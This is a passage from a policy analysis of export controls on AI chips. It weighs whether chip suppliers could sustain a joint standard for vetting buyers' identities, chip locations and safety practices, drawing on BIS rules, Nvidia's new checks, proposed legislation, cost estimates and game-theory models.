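| Lithography machines | ASML | Only maker of the type needed for the latest chips | Foundries |
| Foundries, which make chips for other firms | TSMC, Samsung | TSMC technology in 99% of AI chips (2024) | Chip designers |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | SK Hynix has over half of high-bandwidth memory (2025) | Chip designers and others |
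| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | Nvidia has about two-thirds (late 2025) | Clouds, AI laboratories, server builders, distributors |
| Servers | Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, HPE, Gigabyte | Several large firms | Data centres, resellers |
| Distribution and resale | TD Synnex, Ingram Micro, Arrow | A few distributors, very many resellers | Data centres and other users |

The smelters in the conflict-minerals scheme were few in number, and they were also the last firms able to tell where the metal came from. No stage of the chip industry combines these two advantages. The stages with the fewest firms are those of ASML and TSMC, but TSMC knows which company designed a chip and has no particular reason to know who will buy it. A reseller in Malaysia may know the buyer personally, but there are far too many resellers for a code with few members.

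Chip designers are the best compromise because they are few and sell directly to many of the biggest customers, but they don't see every end user. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that some users buy from Nvidia, some from server builders, and others from resellers that buy from distributors. In the last case, Nvidia may be two or three sales away from the company that uses the chips.

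### Scarce chips make a refusal cheaper

Refusing a buyer costs a supplier little when it has more orders than it can fill. Suppose a supplier can make 100,000 chips a quarter and has orders for 120,000. If it refuses a buyer who wanted 10,000, it can sell those chips to other customers and loses nothing. If orders total only 95,000, the same refusal costs it the whole margin on 10,000 chips. In a shortage, rivals also have less reason to supply the refused buyer. A competitor that has sold out can do so only by turning away another customer, so it gains much less from the sale than in the two-supplier game.

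Some signs suggest supply was still tight in late 2026, but they don't show how tight. In October, the market research firm Jon Peddie Research (2026) summed up the AI processor industry with the phrase "memory sets the pace". AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, which only three companies make in quantity, so a memory shortage would hold back every chip designer.

Tunguz's account of the neoclouds complicates this. They need Nvidia's financial support to buy its chips, and their share of its data-centre sales fell from 45.3% to 44.1% in a quarter when Nvidia tightened the terms. A seller that helps finance its customers does not have an endless queue of cash buyers. Chip shortages also tend to end, and a code that works only while suppliers are sold out would fail once refusing a buyer meant losing revenue.

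### What export law requires of a seller

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers American export rules, which require a licence to send advanced AI chips to certain countries or companies, or for certain uses. In its "Know Your Customer" guidance, BIS also advises exporters to look for red flags, such as an order that doesn't match the buyer's business or equipment that doesn't suit its intended site.

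An exporter that sees a red flag has a duty to inquire. If a furniture importer founded three months ago orders 2,000 AI servers, for example, the exporter has to find out why before it ships them. It also may not "self-blind", or deliberately avoid learning awkward facts, for instance by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for.

According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the distributor or reseller intended to divert them. The reseller is liable even if it is foreign, because US export law still applies to the chips after they leave the country. BIS can fine a foreign reseller from Washington, but a criminal case may depend on extradition.

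The knowledge standard partly discourages suppliers from investigating their buyers. A company that investigates thoroughly will find more red flags and so take on more duties, while one that does the minimum stays ignorant without quite being willfully blind. Under the same standard, sharing facts about buyers could create duties for suppliers without any agreement among them. If an independent body told every supplier that a foreign buyer's registered address was an empty office, each would have to resolve that red flag before exporting.

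Exporters mostly vet buyers by collecting documents. They ask for the buyer's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements, and some compare the answers with a local business register. This catches a careless front company, but a well-prepared one can supply every document. The Wire China describes how a shell company in Houston bought thousands of Nvidia chips from Lenovo. Smugglers can also fool inspectors. A 2026 indictment alleges that smugglers with ties to Super Micro showed inspectors dummy servers with real-looking labels and serial numbers.

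BIS can't make up for weak checks by vetting buyers itself. Avellar and Grunewald say the agency has a small budget and outdated technology, and they doubt that the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would fully close the gap.

American suppliers all have to obey the same export rules, so they risk losing sales to one another mainly when they vet buyers more strictly than the law requires. If Nvidia asks a Malaysian neocloud for its full list of shareholders and AMD accepts a company registration, the neocloud may prefer AMD, even though both suppliers may have complied with the law.

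Until recently the rules also did not directly cover computing power that foreigners rent over the internet. A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Data centres that want American chips now have a reason to vet their own customers, whom the chip supplier usually does not meet.

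### A government list of chip designers

In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued a due diligence rule for foundries. Huawei had obtained chips made by TSMC, a case that showed how Chinese firms could order through shell companies and intermediary designers. Foundries had relied largely on customers' own descriptions of what their chips could do, which offered little protection against customers who lied.

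*The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the new system covers logic chips (those that process data) made with 16/14-nanometre technology or finer. These include many ordinary chips as well as AI chips. To export one without a licence, the foundry needs a statement of the chip's capabilities from a designer or packaging company that BIS has vetted. Packaging companies cut finished chips apart, enclose them and test them.

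Until 13 April 2026, the rule let designers in Taiwan or a close US ally become "authorised" if they were not headquartered in China and their foundry carried out an extra know-your-customer check and reported on them to BIS. After that date, they had to apply to BIS for "approved" status. Chinese designers could obtain neither status, so they needed an approved packager from outside China to vouch for their chips.

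The arrangement resembles the conformant list of smelters, because a company at a stage of the supply chain with few firms relies on someone else's check. Being left off the list can hurt a chip designer much more than a smelter. An unlisted smelter can sell to buyers who don't care, perhaps at a small discount. If neither the designer nor the packager of a chip has BIS's approval, the foundry needs a licence to export it, and the designer has hardly any other foundries to try. The same rule applies to Samsung, so it gains nothing from TSMC's caution.

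But the foundry rule also led to some of the same kind of avoidance as the conflict-minerals law. CSIS cites reports that TSMC stopped shipping orders packaged at plants in China, even where the packaging company had approval.

The list doesn't help suppliers vet the buyers of finished chips. It can prevent Huawei from ordering from TSMC through a fake design firm, but Nvidia can't use it to find out who is behind a new data centre in Thailand.

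### Nvidia's new checks

Restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China in September 2026, according to C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks. Suspicion later centred on Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore, and on the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive.

On 17 November Nvidia's board created a committee of three directors on national security and export controls. The committee will meet at least quarterly and will hire independent experts. Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, said the company had "both a responsibility and an opportunity to lead the industry" on national security. On 30 November Nvidia announced two new posts, chief compliance officer and vice-president for global intelligence, and promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

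The most concrete change is that Nvidia will require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, software that lets a data centre verify the identity and location of its chips for a BIS audit. Nvidia had introduced the software as an option.

Avellar and Grunewald explain how Nvidia's location technology works. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, and servers at known locations time its replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away and cannot be in China. An owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look further away. Making it look closer is harder, though a smuggler might manage it with unusually fast connections or by taking over one of the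 servers. The method also cannot locate a chip while it is in a warehouse or on a ship.

The same paper estimates that the chip software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year to run. Nvidia's data-centre business sold $107.6 billion in one quarter. At that rate, even the highest running cost would be about 0.003% of a year's sales.

Fleet Intelligence so far covers a small share of the chips in use. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if each did the work of three H100s, together they would have only a tenth of the computing power Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025. The new requirement will raise the number of GPUs covered, but it exempts American buyers like the Houston shell company.

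Nvidia is screening unilaterally, so a foreign neocloud that objects to the software, whether because it has something to hide or just dislikes the supervision, can ask AMD for chips instead. Nvidia's technical lead and market share make this less of a threat than it would be to a small supplier, which is perhaps why Nvidia can go first.

Huang, by then reinstated, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether such companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for years to raise profits.

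In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or planned to. This wording closely follows the knowledge standard. It leaves open whether better checks would have given Nvidia reason to believe a buyer was doing so, which was the senators' complaint.

Huang also said he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling", a point that a supporter of a joint code might also make. He called for industry and government to work together and promised to share information with the US government. He did not propose an industry code under which Nvidia, AMD and Google would adopt the same conditions for buyers or tell each other whom they had refused. In a November statement, Jones referred to working with "government and industry partners" on a framework,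 but did not name the partners or any rule it would contain.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may make location checks compulsory. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The bill would require makers of advanced AI chips to build location verification into them before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, but it has not become law. By mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills that Congress might add to the annual defence bill.

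The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a November article in *MIT Technology Review* in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Foster acknowledged the company had put nothing in writing.

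Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection is not neutral evidence, but it is consistent with other reports. Developers have already built a prototype for the H100, and Alphabet reportedly tracks its TPUs to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling such software "technically feasible to develop".

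The main dispute seems to be about scale. Trade associations want someone to validate the technology across a global deployment before Congress requires it. The Action Fund replies that this demand is circular, because nobody can validate the technology at that scale without deploying it. Nvidia's new requirement for foreign neoclouds may provide much of that validation.

Nvidia may also have more reason to support the act now than its trade association had in March. Once Nvidia tracks its foreign customers' chips, a law that makes AMD and Google do the same removes a disadvantage against those competitors. The large DNA suppliers asked Congress to make screening compulsory partly for this reason.

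### Safety practices and existing cooperation

Suppose that an American AI laboratory with well-known owners orders 50,000 chips for a data centre in Texas. The purchase would not be an export. The laboratory would pass the identity and location checks described above even if it had never tested whether its models could help with cyberattacks. The same is largely true of a laboratory in an allied country.

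Under US rules, an American who helps to train an AI model may need a licence if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for a country under a US arms embargo. Avellar and Grunewald also propose comparing a buyer's declared use with its line of business, so that a small biology laboratory placing an enormous order would attract questions. Both measures are meant to catch buyers with a forbidden purpose and would miss a well-meaning buyer that takes poor precautions.

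Buyers may themselves create a scheme for examining how they use their chips. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, is developing an assurance framework for Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains, to make the use of computing power more transparent. Knowing what customers run on the chips would be a first step towards safety conditions, but a supplier would still have to decide which uses or precautions were unacceptable.

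Chip companies already cooperate in checking their own suppliers. AMD, Marvell, Micron and Qualcomm work together to train suppliers in due diligence, and chip companies also rely on the shared smelter audits. None of them loses a customer by doing so. They could extend the training to cover red flags among buyers without agreeing on whom to refuse, but a chip company that acted on a red flag could still lose the order to a competitor that did not.

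## Whether a joint standard for AI chip buyers would hold

Nvidia's chief executive has called for cooperation against smuggling but has not proposed a joint standard for buyers. Researchers have already designed most of the parts for one. A standard that required suppliers to check who their buyers are and where the chips end up would probably hold, because the checks are cheap and export law already forbids the most dangerous sales. A standard that also required suppliers to deny chips to AI developers with poor safety practices would be much more fragile, because there is no agreed way to test those practices and selling to such developers is usually legal.

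### What the standard would require

Suppose that a cloud company in Malaysia wants to buy 10,000 chips at $50,000 each. Under a standard assembled from existing proposals, the sale would have five steps:

1. An accredited firm verifies the buyer's owners, directors, sites and intended use, compares the names with government lists, and puts its findings in one file.
2. Any supplier that the buyer approaches can read the file. Each supplier decides alone whether to sell and records its reasons.
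3. The sales contract states where the chips will run, lets inspectors visit, and bars resale to anyone without a file. It also obliges the buyer to check customers who rent large amounts of computing power.
4. After delivery, inspectors visit sites at random.
5. Once a year, an auditor samples each supplier's sales to see whether it read the files and followed up red flags.

US courts would probably judge this version under the rule of reason, because the suppliers do not agree to refuse anyone.

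The file follows the "enhanced" know-your-customer checks that Avellar and Grunewald propose for high-risk sales. The firm would trace shareholders through corporate records, usually with a commercial database, which may reveal a parent company that the buyer left out. If the database omits the parent, the firm will miss it too. Ownership matters because a company may obtain chips through a subsidiary. Quartz (2026) reported on whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, without the licences they needed.

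The yearly audit in step 5 is also their idea. For each customer above a certain size, the exporter would upload a report to BIS, the US export agency. Software would compare the reports with licences and shipping records, so an exporter that had shipped 10,000 chips to a customer without uploading a report on it would stand out.

Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as only moderately effective, since a sophisticated smuggler could get past them. They have more confidence in site inspections and in random return requests, which are untried. A chip's owner would have 24–48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy or similar office, which would be hard if the chip were in China. The ratings are the researchers' judgement, and nobody has tested them.

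### Who hires the inspectors

BIS can't do the inspections itself. It makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all controlled goods and has one export control officer for the whole of Southeast Asia and Australasia. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (Aarne and Grunewald, 2026) therefore proposes that importers hire private auditors. BIS would accredit the auditors, approve their inspection plans and penalise any that failed to carry them out. Accounting firms and testing companies could compete for the work.

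BIS could require an audit as a condition of an export licence, or waive the licence for buyers that have an auditor. It has already attached similar conditions to some sales. According to Baker McKenzie, a January 2026 rule lets BIS consider exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, but only with customer checks, safeguards on remote access and independent testing in the United States.

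Aarne and Grunewald estimate that 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, if inspectors visited larger sites more often. In a simplified calculation where the chance of a visit is proportional to a site's share of the chips, each inspection has a 0.7% chance of reaching a site with 7,000 of the million chips. The chance that this site escapes all 420 inspections over six months is 0.993⁴²⁰, or about 5%. A site with 700 chips would escape about three-quarters of the time. Smugglers would therefore do better with many small sites, so the standard would need location software or return requests for small sites.

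The weak point is that an importer who chooses its own auditor will prefer a lenient one. Suppose an auditor earns $100,000 a year from a client and would lose an accreditation worth $5 million if BIS caught it hiding a diversion. Reporting the diversion is the better financial choice only if the chance of getting caught is above 2%. With 10 million chips under inspection, BIS would have to repeat about 170 of 8,400 visits a year to reach that level. A competent agency could do that, but Salehi, a lawyer at Parker Poe, describes a recent government audit that found BIS was not effectively monitoring certain checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong.

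A chip standard should copy the better arrangement in the conflict-minerals programme, where the smelter pays for the audit but the programme picks the auditor and limits repeat contracts. Auditors should also rely as little as possible on the buyer's own documents. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that end-use certificates and letters of assurance are buyers' statements about themselves, and a smuggler will not admit to smuggling in one.

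### Cloud customers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a scheme that relies on cloud companies' ability to disconnect a customer at any time. The companies would have to identify any customer that used about as much computing power as it took to train leading models such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train.

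Cloud companies already count chip-hours to bill customers, so they could set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold and cut off a customer that reached it without completing the checks. The customer would name its directors, its main owners and the purpose of its project, and the cloud company would report high-risk cases to the government. The cloud company would not need to look at the customer's data or code.

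Egan and Heim took the idea from banking, where it worked badly until regulators enforced it. US banks largely neglected their duty to report large transactions from 1972 until 1985. That year, a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Customers then began splitting their transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that it would impose customer checks and reporting duties on US cloud companies and their foreign resellers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the proposal as not enacted.

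Export law has since made part of the scheme mandatory. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power fell outside its rules. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* narrowed that exception by requiring data centres to get a licence to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers customers from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and their subsidiaries elsewhere. It requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers.

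Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. That is much lower than the threshold Egan and Heim had in mind, but the rule covers far fewer customers. Under the rule, a French start-up with no Chinese owner can rent any amount of computing power without a licence.

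*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, as arguing that cloud checks conflict with privacy rules. Using billing records addresses much of this objection if the aim is only to identify the customer. But a safety condition would require knowing what the customer is doing, which billing records can't show.

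### Identity is easier to check than safety

Suppliers' interests mostly align with the law on verifying buyers' identities and preventing chips from being diverted. A supplier that knowingly sells to a forbidden buyer risks prosecution, and one that sells carelessly risks a Senate hearing. All suppliers have to check their buyers, though they may disagree about how thoroughly.

A DNA supplier can compare an order with a list of regulated pathogens, but chip suppliers have no comparable list of unacceptable AI safety practices. They also deliver the chips before the customer has trained a model on them, so they have no such model to test at the time of sale.

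Suppliers could test the customer's previous model, for instance to see whether it can carry out cyberattacks. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests for dangerous capabilities miss unknown ways a model could fail. It favors a limit on the computing power used in training, with tests to help adjust the limit over time. Computing power is easier to measure, but it indicates the size of a project and not how careful the developers are.

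Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies could confirm that customers follow safe development practices if the government made the AI industry's voluntary commitments compulsory. The government should set the rules before suppliers enforce them, because otherwise a few chip companies would decide which AI laboratories were safe enough to operate, and some of those companies own stakes in laboratories or compete with them.

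Until then, a standard could ask every buyer of more than, say, 10,000 chips to disclose whether outsiders had tested its latest model, for which dangers and with what results. Suppliers would refuse only buyers that did not answer. The conflict-minerals rule is a discouraging precedent, since most companies that investigated where their minerals came from could not find out, but an AI developer at least knows what it has done with its own models.

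### What shared vetting would cost

For a rough estimate, suppose that 2,000 buyers a year need a full check at $20,000 each, and that 10 million chips are under inspection at a yearly cost of $2.5 million per million chips, as Aarne and Grunewald estimate.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Checks on 2,000 buyers | $40 million |
| Inspections covering 10 million chips | $25 million |
| Servers for location checks (upper estimate) | $12.5 million |
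| Audits of suppliers and administration (assumed) | $10 million |
| Total | $87.5 million |

The inspection figure looks low because it implies about $3,000 a visit, less than half the price of a smelter audit. At $6,500 a visit, the total would rise to about $117 million. But Aarne and Grunewald regard their figure as an upper bound because auditors would compete to find cheaper methods.

Nvidia's data-centre business alone sells about $430 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate. If we also assume that half of that is margin, the whole scheme would cost 0.04% of that margin. Even if the estimate is ten times too low, the cost is under half a percent. Customer checks can become expensive: US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022, but they have far more customers than AI chip suppliers do.

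Sharing buyer checks would save each of four suppliers $30 million a year, but refusing the Malaysian company's $500 million order could cost one of them $250 million in margin.

### How a shortage changes the game

That loss assumes that the supplier has no other buyer for the chips. In the original two-supplier game, a risky order was worth $100 million in margin, a sale by either firm cost each of them $60 million in expected harm, and both firms sold. Now suppose chips are so scarce that a supplier that refuses an order can immediately sell the chips to someone else. Accepting the risky order then earns the supplier only the premium that buyer offers over the next customer, say $10 million. These numbers are all illustrative.

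A supplier that sells alone gets 10 − 60 = −50. If both are willing to sell, they split the premium and each gets 5 − 60 = −55. The table gives A's result first and B's second, in millions of dollars.

| | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 0, 0 | −60, −50 |
| A sells | −50, −60 | −55, −55 |

A does better to refuse if it expects B to refuse (0 against −50), and to sell if it expects B to sell (−55 against −60). Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither supplier gains by selling when the other refuses, so each will refuse if it is confident enough that the other will too.

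It does not need much. Let *p* be the chance that B refuses. Refusing gives A an average of −60(1 − *p*), and selling gives −50*p* − 55(1 − *p*). Refusing is at least as good when *p* is 1/11 or more, about 9%. With a premium of *m* instead of 10, the condition becomes

*p* ≥ *m*/(120 − *m*)

At a premium of 40, A needs to be 50% confident that B will also refuse to sell. At 60, A needs to be certain. Above 60, A does better by selling whatever B does, so the situation is a prisoner's dilemma again.

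If an outside supplier serves the buyer anyway, the harm of 60 occurs whatever the two suppliers do. A supplier that refuses then gets −60, while one that sells gets −50 if the other refuses or −55 if both sell, so each again does better by selling.

In practice the outsider may be unable to deliver. If A expects B to refuse and an outsider has a chance *q* of filling the order, A loses an average of 60*q* by refusing and 50 by selling. A should therefore refuse as long as *q* is below five-sixths. At a premium of 40, the limit falls to one-third. Inferior chips have a similar effect. If an outsider is sure to deliver but its chips would cause only 30 of harm, A should still refuse at a premium of 10.

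When the shortage ends, the risky buyer is worth the full 100 again. Without an outsider, getting suppliers to refuse would again require patience or penalties, as in the original game. With a reliable outsider, patience would not help, because each supplier would get −60 if both refused and −10 if both sold. A fine on the seller could still work if it exceeded 10 during the shortage and 100 afterwards.

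A code would therefore be easiest to start now, while chips are scarce, and harder to keep once they are plentiful. Suppliers can join without believing the code will outlast the shortage, because refusing buyers who fail vetting is already in their interest until then. But a clean record from those years would be weak evidence that they would refuse such buyers when they had chips to spare. They should agree on audits and penalties during the shortage, when they would give up little by accepting them.

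### Possible defectors

AMD has more to gain from a risky order than Nvidia, because a new customer may also adopt its software and come back. It also has less to lose. If a scandal led to rules that cost the industry $200 million, split by late-2025 market share, Nvidia would lose about $131 million and AMD about $10 million. De Beers similarly had more reason than a small dealer to care about conflict diamonds. Export law largely corrects this imbalance for forbidden buyers by punishing the seller, but nothing corrects it for buyers with poor safety practices.

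Google and Amazon can avoid any condition on buyers by using their own chips. A safety standard would apply to laboratories that buy chips but exempt Google's laboratory, which competes with them. Egan and Heim suggest their checks could also cover computing power that large technology companies use in-house. A chip standard would need to cover this use too, with an outside auditor, or buyers would have good reason to call it unfair.

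Renting from cloud resellers is the easiest way around a refusal to sell chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a customer can split its computing across several providers or countries. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of five unrelated clouds would have 3,500 without exceeding the new export threshold at any of them. Splitting is more useful for running a finished model than for training a large one, because training works best on one tightly connected cluster. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites the argument that powerful models anyone can download have made controls on a few big clouds partly obsolete.

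Cloud companies could detect some splitting by comparing customer lists. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the names on both lists without revealing the others. They also ask US authorities for antitrust guidance on such exchanges, and cite an earlier government statement that well-designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

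Huawei would be the supplier outside the standard, though for now it competes mainly inside China. Once it has chips to export, a buyer elsewhere that American suppliers had refused because of its safety practices could buy from Huawei instead.

Strict conditions might also help other foreign suppliers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that tracking features could make American chips look like instruments of US policy and give competitors an opening. It cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip whose keys the US government would have held. Foreign firms used it as an argument for their own products. The worry is reasonable in the long run, but for now few rivals outside the United States and China have advanced AI chips to offer.

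### TSMC as the enforcer

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, so in theory it could enforce the standard by giving some of an offender's production capacity to another designer. If the offender sells $20 billion of chips a year at a 50% margin, losing 1% of its capacity would cost it $100 million in profit, as much as the risky order was worth in the original game. This would cost TSMC nothing in a shortage, when other designers are waiting for capacity, but in a glut TSMC would lose revenue.

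TSMC has little reason to volunteer to enforce the standard. The chip designers are its customers. It doesn't see who buys their finished chips, so it would have to act on reports from auditors or rivals. It would also be helping designers punish a competitor, as the Fashion Originators' Guild did. A threat to cut off a designer completely would not be credible, because a cutoff would punish thousands of lawful buyers for one bad sale.

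TSMC already polices its customers, but it does so to enforce US law against chip designers that disguise their identity, under the foundry rule that followed the Huawei case. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips through front companies, according to CSIS. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule gives foundries fewer ways to clear a chip from an unapproved designer.

TSMC could help a buyers' standard more by reporting how many chips it makes for each designer. Suppose it reports making a million working chips for a designer whose records show 940,000 delivered and 30,000 in stock. Auditors would ask about the missing 30,000, as a smelter's auditor does when the amount of metal does not match the amount of ore. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to keep a register of chips and their owners, and BIS could use TSMC's figures to check whether the register was complete.

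### The cases side by side

| | Conflict minerals | Rough diamonds | Project finance | DNA synthesis | AI chips (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is vetted | Smelters | Origin of stones | Borrowers' projects | Customers and sequences | Buyers and location of chips |
| Who pays | Smelters for audits, manufacturers for tracing | Mainly governments and traders | Mainly borrowers | Each supplier | Importers for audits, suppliers for buyers' files |
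| Outside option | Buyers who ask nothing | Smuggling | Banks outside the code | Hundreds of suppliers, many with no public sign of screening | Smuggling, rented chips, later perhaps Huawei |
| Sanction | Removal from the list | Ban on trade, if no member objects | Removal for not reporting or paying | Loss of federally funded sales from 2027 | Export penalties for identity, none for safety |
| Result | Cheap shared audits, no fall in violence | Most legal trade certified, abuses by states ignored | Wide adoption, little evidence about projects | Most suppliers filled test orders | Untested |

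A buyer refused under a joint chip standard would have few other suppliers to turn to, at least while Huawei has few chips to export. No other code for vetting customers or borrowers has so few competing suppliers. The sanction depends entirely on the purpose of the check. A chip standard would have a stronger sanction for identity checks than banks or DNA suppliers have had, but a weaker one for checks on safety practices than the minerals programme, which can at least remove a smelter from a list that some customers use.

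### Objections

Nvidia may not need a code, since it has most of the market and has already tightened its own checks. In the shortage game, a rival needs only 9% confidence that Nvidia will refuse an order to refuse it as well. Nvidia could provide that confidence without any agreement by publishing a rule and building a record of refusals. This is a good argument for Nvidia to go first, but it is weaker when chips are plentiful, because AMD or Google would then earn the full margin on every order Nvidia refused.

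A code may also shut out small buyers. A $20,000 check adds 4% to the cost of ten chips but 0.004% to the cost of 10,000. Responding to the 2024 cloud proposal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for an assessment of what small businesses would pay. A chip standard could exempt small orders and fund the checks with a levy on each chip. The standard should add up a year's purchases by the same owners, so that buyers can't avoid checks by splitting orders, as bank customers split transactions. Buyers should also be able to correct their files and appeal to a body that includes no suppliers.

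Industry programmes can delay laws. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, asked the Commerce Department to promote "industry-vetted" programmes against abuse before it put the cloud rule into effect. The Chamber also preferred best practices to compulsory customer checks. The rule is still a proposal, although these comments may not be the reason. A chip code is unlikely to forestall laws on identity and diversion, since BIS and Congress are already writing them. The risk is greater for safety practices, because legislators could conclude from a weak disclosure scheme that the industry had dealt with the problem. If the scheme had an expiry date, they would at least have to look at the problem again.

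The largest buyers may have more power than the suppliers. If five hyperscalers bought equal amounts at the latest rate, each would account for about $12 billion of Nvidia's quarterly sales. Even in a shortage, Nvidia could not easily find other customers with that much money, and Google and Amazon could make more of their own chips. The hyperscalers would easily pass an identity check, but suppliers are unlikely to refuse them over poor safety practices. A voluntary safety condition would therefore mostly bind smaller clouds and laboratories, and governments would have to impose it on the largest buyers.
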